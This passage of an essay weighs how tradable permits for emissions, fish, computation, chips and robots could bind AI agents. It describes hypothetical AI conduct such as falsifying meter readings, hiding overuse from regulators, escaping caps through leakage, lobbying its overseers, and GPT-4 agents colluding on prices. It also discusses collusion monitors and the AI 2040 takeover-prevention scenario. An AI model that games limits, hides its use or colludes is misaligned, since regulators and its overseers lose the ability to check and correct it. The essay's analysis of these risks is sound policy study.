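The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue more broadly in "Law-Following AI" (2025) that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws even when the people they work for tell them not to. They warn against "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and would break the law for them. They also suggest that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of legal persons. At present, the duty to surrender allowances falls on the company that runs the plant.

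Permit limits are among the easier laws for an AI agent to follow. A limit of 100 tonnes needs little interpretation, whereas to take reasonable care, the agent would have to predict what a court would consider reasonable.

### An AI with 100 allowances

Suppose an AI runs the power supply of a glass company and holds 100 allowances for the year, each covering one tonne of emissions. The company's planned production would emit 120 tonnes.

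The AI can insulate the furnaces and run them less, so that the company emits 100 tonnes. It can also buy 20 allowances from another company, which then has to emit 20 tonnes less. Both options follow the rule and keep total emissions within the cap.

It could instead move some of the work to a plant in a region without a cap. If that work would have emitted 20 tonnes at home and emits 30 tonnes there, the company causes 130 tonnes in total. This follows the rule if the cap applies only to emissions from certain plants, because the AI has used exactly the permits it holds, but it breaks the rule if the capped resource is the atmosphere, because the AI has put 130 tonnes into it with 100 permits.

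Weak offset credits let the company's net emissions exceed 100 tonnes even though the law treats it as compliant. The AI could also buy 5,000 allowances and hold them to push up the price, or persuade the government to issue another 20.

| What the AI does | Net emissions it causes | Breaks a rule about covered plants? | Breaks a rule about the whole atmosphere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts 20 tonnes | 100 | No | No |
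| Moves work to an uncapped region | 130 | No | Yes |
| Buys 20 credits, of which 5 are real | 115 | No | Yes |
| Buys 5,000 allowances and uses 100 | 100 | No | No |
| Lobbies successfully for 20 more allowances | 120 | No | No |

The rule about covered plants is definite, but it allows everything in the table. The rule about the atmosphere forbids more and is much harder to apply, because leakage and the value of a credit both depend on what would otherwise have happened. For example, if the AI's cuts make glass more expensive and a customer buys from a foreign factory instead, the AI would have to decide whether it caused that factory's emissions. It would then be acting on its own estimates again.

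It seems better to keep the definite rule and add specific bans. Designers could forbid the AI from using offset credits or holding many more allowances than the company needs. A ban on moving work abroad is harder to write, since companies move work for many good reasons. California has the same difficulty in deciding whether a utility changed suppliers to escape its cap. Requiring the AI to record its reasons before it acts would give officials more evidence than they usually get from human managers, though the recorded reasons might not be the real ones.

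Critch's preference for AI systems with both a goal and a scope is relevant to lobbying and cornering. The scope limits what a system may consider and do in pursuit of its goal. An electrician should not sneak into a customer's house to unplug a heater, even if this would prevent an electrical fault. By the same reasoning, an AI in charge of a power supply should leave the size of the cap alone. Critch also holds that an AI that people can correct must not interfere with their thinking about whether to correct it. Lobbying for a larger cap comes close to such interference, because it tries to influence the people who set the AI's limit. The company's managers can still tell the government what a tighter cap would cost them.

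The definite rule is also stricter than European law, which lets a company emit now and buy the allowances months later, before the surrender deadline. An AI that must hold the allowances first might have to shut down a furnace in December because the market is closed, and a furnace full of cooling glass can be expensive to repair. Letting a named manager authorise an exception would avoid this, but it would also give managers a way around the limit.

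### Does a permit count as a boundary?

Under Critch's distinction, a permit limit is a social norm rather than a boundary. But one of his own examples of a boundary violation is moving money from one company to another without permission from the people concerned. A company is a legal convention, and its bank balance is a ledger entry, much like a permit in a registry. Critch's practical reason for favoring boundaries over preferences was that several observers can see them, and several observers can also read a registry and a meter.

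The comparison with money works well if the AI takes another holder's permit, but less well if it emits without one. In that case, no particular holder loses anything, and the harm again spreads thinly over everyone. In a fishery, overuse does eventually harm the other holders, because a smaller stock leads to a lower catch limit.

Unlike skin, a line that exists in records can be falsified. An AI could satisfy the rule on paper by changing the meter reading instead of the emissions, so the rule has to protect the meter and the registry as well as the resource. Human companies have the same incentive to cheat, as the forged coal samples in China showed.

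### When the cap is wrong or missing

If a cap is too high, an AI that obeys it can still help to destroy the resource, as an AI on a mackerel trawler could have done while keeping to its quota. The same is true of human skippers, and the fault lies with the governments that set the quotas.

AI might make a cap that is set too high more harmful, though. Unused water licences once gave Australia's rivers some protection. AI agents that constantly searched for a use or a buyer would leave few licences unused, so governments could no longer rely on that protection. A permit sets only an upper limit, so an AI could still tell its owner that scientists recommend using less. The owner should probably make that decision, because an AI that decided how much less to use would have to weigh harms again.

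A wealthy buyer could also acquire every share of a resource without breaking any rule about permits. Suppose an authority auctions all permits each year, and AI-run companies start with 1 per cent of the spending. If their spending grows by 50 per cent a year and everyone else's grows by 2 per cent, they buy about half of the permits after 12 years and 99 per cent after 24.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes an economy that could develop in this way. AI systems manage their own income and respect human property rights. People keep what they have, but their share of the world's capital gradually shrinks towards zero. The paper adds that the human and AI economies might come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that a capable enough AI might then stop respecting property.

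Rich people and companies can also outbid everyone else, but their fortunes have rarely grown at such rates for so long. A rule about staying within permits doesn't by itself protect people who are outbid. Governments can reserve some permits for people who need them, as the Bering Sea programme did for Alaskan villages, or limit how many anyone may hold. They can also share out the auction revenue, so that people who lose access to the resource at least receive money for it.

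The rule also doesn't cover resources that have no cap, such as most of the minerals in space. An AI that may freely use anything uncapped could take a great deal before a government reacted. If the government later gave out permits based on past use, the AI's owner would receive the largest share. Human companies have the same incentive, but they usually need years to build ships or factories, which gives governments some time to react.

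Forbidding an AI to use any uncapped resource would be far too strict, because hardly any resources have caps. Designers could instead require the AI to get people's approval before its use of an uncapped resource passes a set threshold. Someone would have to choose the threshold, and many AIs that each stay below it could still do great harm together. The threshold would at least prevent a single system from taking most of a new resource at once.

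### A regulator weaker than the agent

Permit schemes rely on an authority that can detect and punish overuse. By the earlier deterrence formula, if an AI hides its use so well that inspectors catch only one overrun in 100, the penalty has to exceed 99 times the gain. Even a penalty that large may not deter a system that does not care about money.

This objection seems decisive against using permits to restrain an AI that wants to exceed them. It matters much less for an AI that developers have built to respect limits, because the permit only has to specify the limit. People still need to verify that the developers succeeded, and a year of meter readings within the limit is weak evidence, because an AI that planned to exceed the limit later would produce the same readings.

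Companies and countries can also be stronger than the body that regulates them. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, for example, could not make Russia accept its mackerel limit. But a government can usually fine a company, close its factory or imprison its directors, whereas it may be unable to do anything comparable to an AI that runs in several countries and can copy itself.

### Language models at a shared lake

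In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation for testing how language models behave when they share a resource. In it, five copies of a model catch fish from the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's fishing doubles, up to that maximum, so each copy can take 10 tonnes a month without reducing the stock.

If each takes 12 tonnes instead, 40 tonnes remain after the first month and grow back to 80. After the second month 20 remain and grow to 40, and in the third month the fishers take everything. The simulation ran for twelve months and let the agents discuss their catches. Other versions involved a shared pasture and pollution.

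Most of the 15 models tested exhausted the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, and also when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates are now mainly of historical interest. Pedro Curvo and colleagues repeated the main experiments in 2025 and added newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. They found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the hint about everyone doing the same, while smaller ones failed without it. In mixed groups, the better models influenced the weaker ones to fish more carefully.

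More capable models sometimes cooperate less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a game in which each player could contribute to a fund that benefited everyone. Players could also join a group whose members could pay to punish those who contributed little. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, cooperated much less than some ordinary models.

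A cap would make the lake problem much easier. In GovSim the agents have to work out a sustainable total, agree on it and trust each other to keep to it. An agent with a permit for 10 tonnes would only have to stop at 10. The experiments show why a group of AIs might need a cap, but they do not test whether the AIs would obey one.

Another experiment is more relevant to the price of permits than to the total. In a paper first released in 2024, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. Each agent was given past prices and sales and told to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not communicate and were not told to collude, but they quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the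 prices went, and some agents' written plans included avoiding a price war as an aim.

Agents that sell permits for different companies could plausibly do the same. Each could obey the permit rule while they all held permits back, and a court would find no agreement between their owners. The experiment had only a few sellers and a simple pattern of demand, whereas a large carbon market has thousands of participants. A local water market with a handful of sellers would be a closer match.

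*Institutional AI*, a January 2026 paper, compared two ways of preventing collusion between AI models in a simulated market where companies choose how much to produce. One was a written ban in the models' instructions, and the other was a public set of rules with automatic penalties when a monitoring program detected signs of coordination. Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without controls and in 5.6 per cent of the runs with penalties. The written ban alone made no reliable difference.

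That is a warning against relying on instructions alone to keep a model within its permits. But a permit limit is more clearly defined than a ban on collusion, so models might follow it more faithfully. To test this directly, researchers could give agents fixed permits and a profitable way to exceed them, and vary the chance of getting caught.

### A cap on computation that follows use

Permits could also limit AI itself. Governments have rarely used tradable permits outside environmental and resource law. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, finds isolated exceptions, such as taxi licences and airport landing slots, and notes that governments have adopted few, if any, of the other proposals for such permits. Two proposals published in 2026 would extend permits to the computation behind AI.

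Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to reduce AI's use of energy and help smaller companies compete. Their scheme covers inference, the computation a model performs when it answers users, and leaves out training, because they fear that a limit on training would hold back research. Large AI companies would receive free allowances for electric power and could trade or bank them. A company's allocation would be

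*Aᵢ* = *Oᵢ* × *B* × *Cᵢ*,

where *Oᵢ* is its output, measured as the number of arithmetic operations it performs, *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and *Cᵢ* is an adjustment that the authority can use to help or penalise a company.

If *Oᵢ* is the company's current output, this formula doesn't fix the total number of allowances. A company that performs twice as many operations receives twice as many allowances, as in China's carbon market. Bornstein and Bedi also mention the EU's practice of using a two-year average, which would let the authority know each year's total in advance, but the total would still follow the industry's use with a delay. A company that halved its power per operation could run twice as many operations on the same allowances. The higher output would later bring it more allowances unless the authority lowered the benchmark just as fast.

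The paper offers a proof that companies use less computation under the scheme. In its model, a company performs *x* operations and balances the remaining errors of its AI, *x*⁻ᵏ, against a cost of *a* per operation. Without permits the best choice is

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k* + 1)),

and with a permit price of *b* per operation it is

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1)).

If *k* is 1, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.03, the company performs 10 units of computation without permits and 5 with them. The number of free allowances does not affect this result, because the paper assumes the permit price instead of deriving it from the cap. Suppose every company is like this one and has allowances for 10 units. Each then wants to sell half of its allowances and nobody wants to buy, so the price falls to zero and they all go back to 10 units.

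The proof also assumes that a company's allocation is fixed. If each extra operation earned an extra allowance straight away, a company exactly at the benchmark would get back every allowance it used, and the permit price would not discourage computation. The price would still encourage the company to use less power per operation, which is Bornstein and Bedi's main aim, but the scheme would not give an AI a limit on total computation.

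The scheme may also do little to reduce emissions where a carbon cap already exists, because of the waterbed effect. Bornstein and Bedi worry more about what they call AI leakage, in which companies move abroad to escape the cost, so they propose free allowances.

### Permits for chips and robots

The other scheme does fix a total. It is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, known as Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 to give safety research more time. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

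Under the plan, countries confine AI-run industry to closely monitored special economic zones. They also cap production of robots and computing hardware, letting it grow no more than fourfold a year. Governments auction permits to build these machines, and companies can trade the permits. By 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

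The revenue pays for a yearly Citizen's Dividend, which is $45,000 in 2032. That is roughly consistent with the permit price, since selling all 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each of 350 million Americans. The dividend matters because few people in the scenario still earn a wage. Rodriguez and Cox report in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo that only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

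Permits for building chips and robots would set a limit on an AI's own expansion. One more chip makes no noticeable difference to anyone's safety, just as one more tonne of carbon dioxide does no noticeable harm, but billions of chips could make a dangerous AI possible. A rule that an AI may not cause anyone to build a chip or robot without a permit would be clearer than a vague rule against seeking too much power.

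The Plan A cap limits the speed of growth more than total size. At fourfold growth a year, the limit rises about 1,000-fold in five years. Carbon and fishing caps protect something nature supplies in limited amounts, so regulators mostly try to hold those caps steady or lower them. The Plan A cap instead protects people's ability to keep up with events. Nobody has a good estimate of how much growth people can handle, so the fourfold figure is a guess, with less evidence behind it than a catch limit has.

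A chip is also a less stable unit than a tonne of carbon dioxide, because better software lets a permit for one chip cover more AI work each year. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending Plan A, the price of a given amount of AI output falls by about 98 per cent a year. Better software accounts for part of that fall. Plan A tries to deal with this by limiting how capable AI systems may become as well as how many chips exist. But it also requires companies to publish their AI research, and a published discovery could let someone train a dangerous model on hardware the cap does not cover.

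Phones and laptops are the obvious candidates. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would require linking together 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world today, which nobody could do in secret. If consumer hardware production were on course to reach about twice its present level, Plan A proposes redesigning the chips so that they could not train AI, or capping production of any that still could.

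Critics have called the necessary monitoring a surveillance state. The essay on chip regulation compares the rules to those for controlled medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections. AI chips should be easier to track than medicines, because only a few factories make them and the largest companies buy most of them. The essay offers less assurance about the concentration of power, because a government could adopt the plan's ban on training new models whose weights anyone can download but leave out the duty to publish research, which is meant to keep a few companies from dominating.

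### Is a robot permit just a tax?

Growiec and colleagues treat Plan A's permits as a mixture of a capital tax and a basic income. A company that pays $200,000 for a permit is in much the same position as one that pays a $200,000 tax on each robot. The permits reduce income inequality because everyone receives part of the proceeds, but a small group still owns the robots. Growiec and colleagues see one advantage over an ordinary capital tax: companies have to pay before they build anything, so they have less opportunity to hide the machine or move it abroad.

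The permits should also keep raising money longer than a tax on AI output would. In the paper's model, once AI can do every essential task, software is abundant, physical equipment such as chips and robots is scarce, and nearly all income goes to the equipment's owners. So a tax on the words that AI systems produce would eventually raise almost nothing relative to the size of the economy.

Growiec and colleagues think that giving everyone a share of capital would do more to spread ownership, but that people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. Governments could in principle give each citizen an equal number of robot permits to rent out, though Icelandic fishing quotas show how quickly permanent sales can move rights away from the people they were meant to benefit.

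Treating the permits as a tax is reasonable for questions about income, but it leaves out their purpose in Plan A. A tax of $200,000 would let companies build 200 million robots if they found it profitable, whereas the cap limits them to the number the permits allow, so a surge in demand raises the permit price instead. Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities favours the cap for a risk that may rise sharply beyond some unknown point. The paper does not examine this, because its policy analysis assumes that people have already avoided an AI takeover.

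### Would governments agree to such a cap?

The countries would first have to divide the total, and the fairest formula isn't obvious. China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, while American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Dividing by past numbers would favour China for robots and the United States for chips, and dividing by population would give China about four times the American share of both. Once negotiations began, each country would also have a reason to build quickly and claim a larger share, as fishing countries did with mackerel.

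A country that cheated could gain much more than one that exceeded a fishing quota. Plan A therefore relies on inspections, on chips that either side can eventually switch off remotely, and on each side's ability to destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapses. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The Montreal Protocol shows that almost every country can accept a shared limit. But governments could see at the time that substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were affordable, and AI chips have no comparable substitute.

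A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that there would still be private companies to buy the permits. The reader argues that politicians who came to believe superintelligence was near and dangerous would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave the technology in private hands. A government that owned all the data centres would not need a market between them, but it would still need a limit that it and its rivals could check.

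The permits have had less scrutiny than other parts of the plan. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi listed five points he expected people to discuss. They included the deal with China and the monitoring of computing power, but not the permits. A country could try robot permits without waiting for a treaty. It would risk losing factories to countries without a cap, but it would learn how to define a robot, what companies would pay for a permit and how many robots they would build if they didn't need one.
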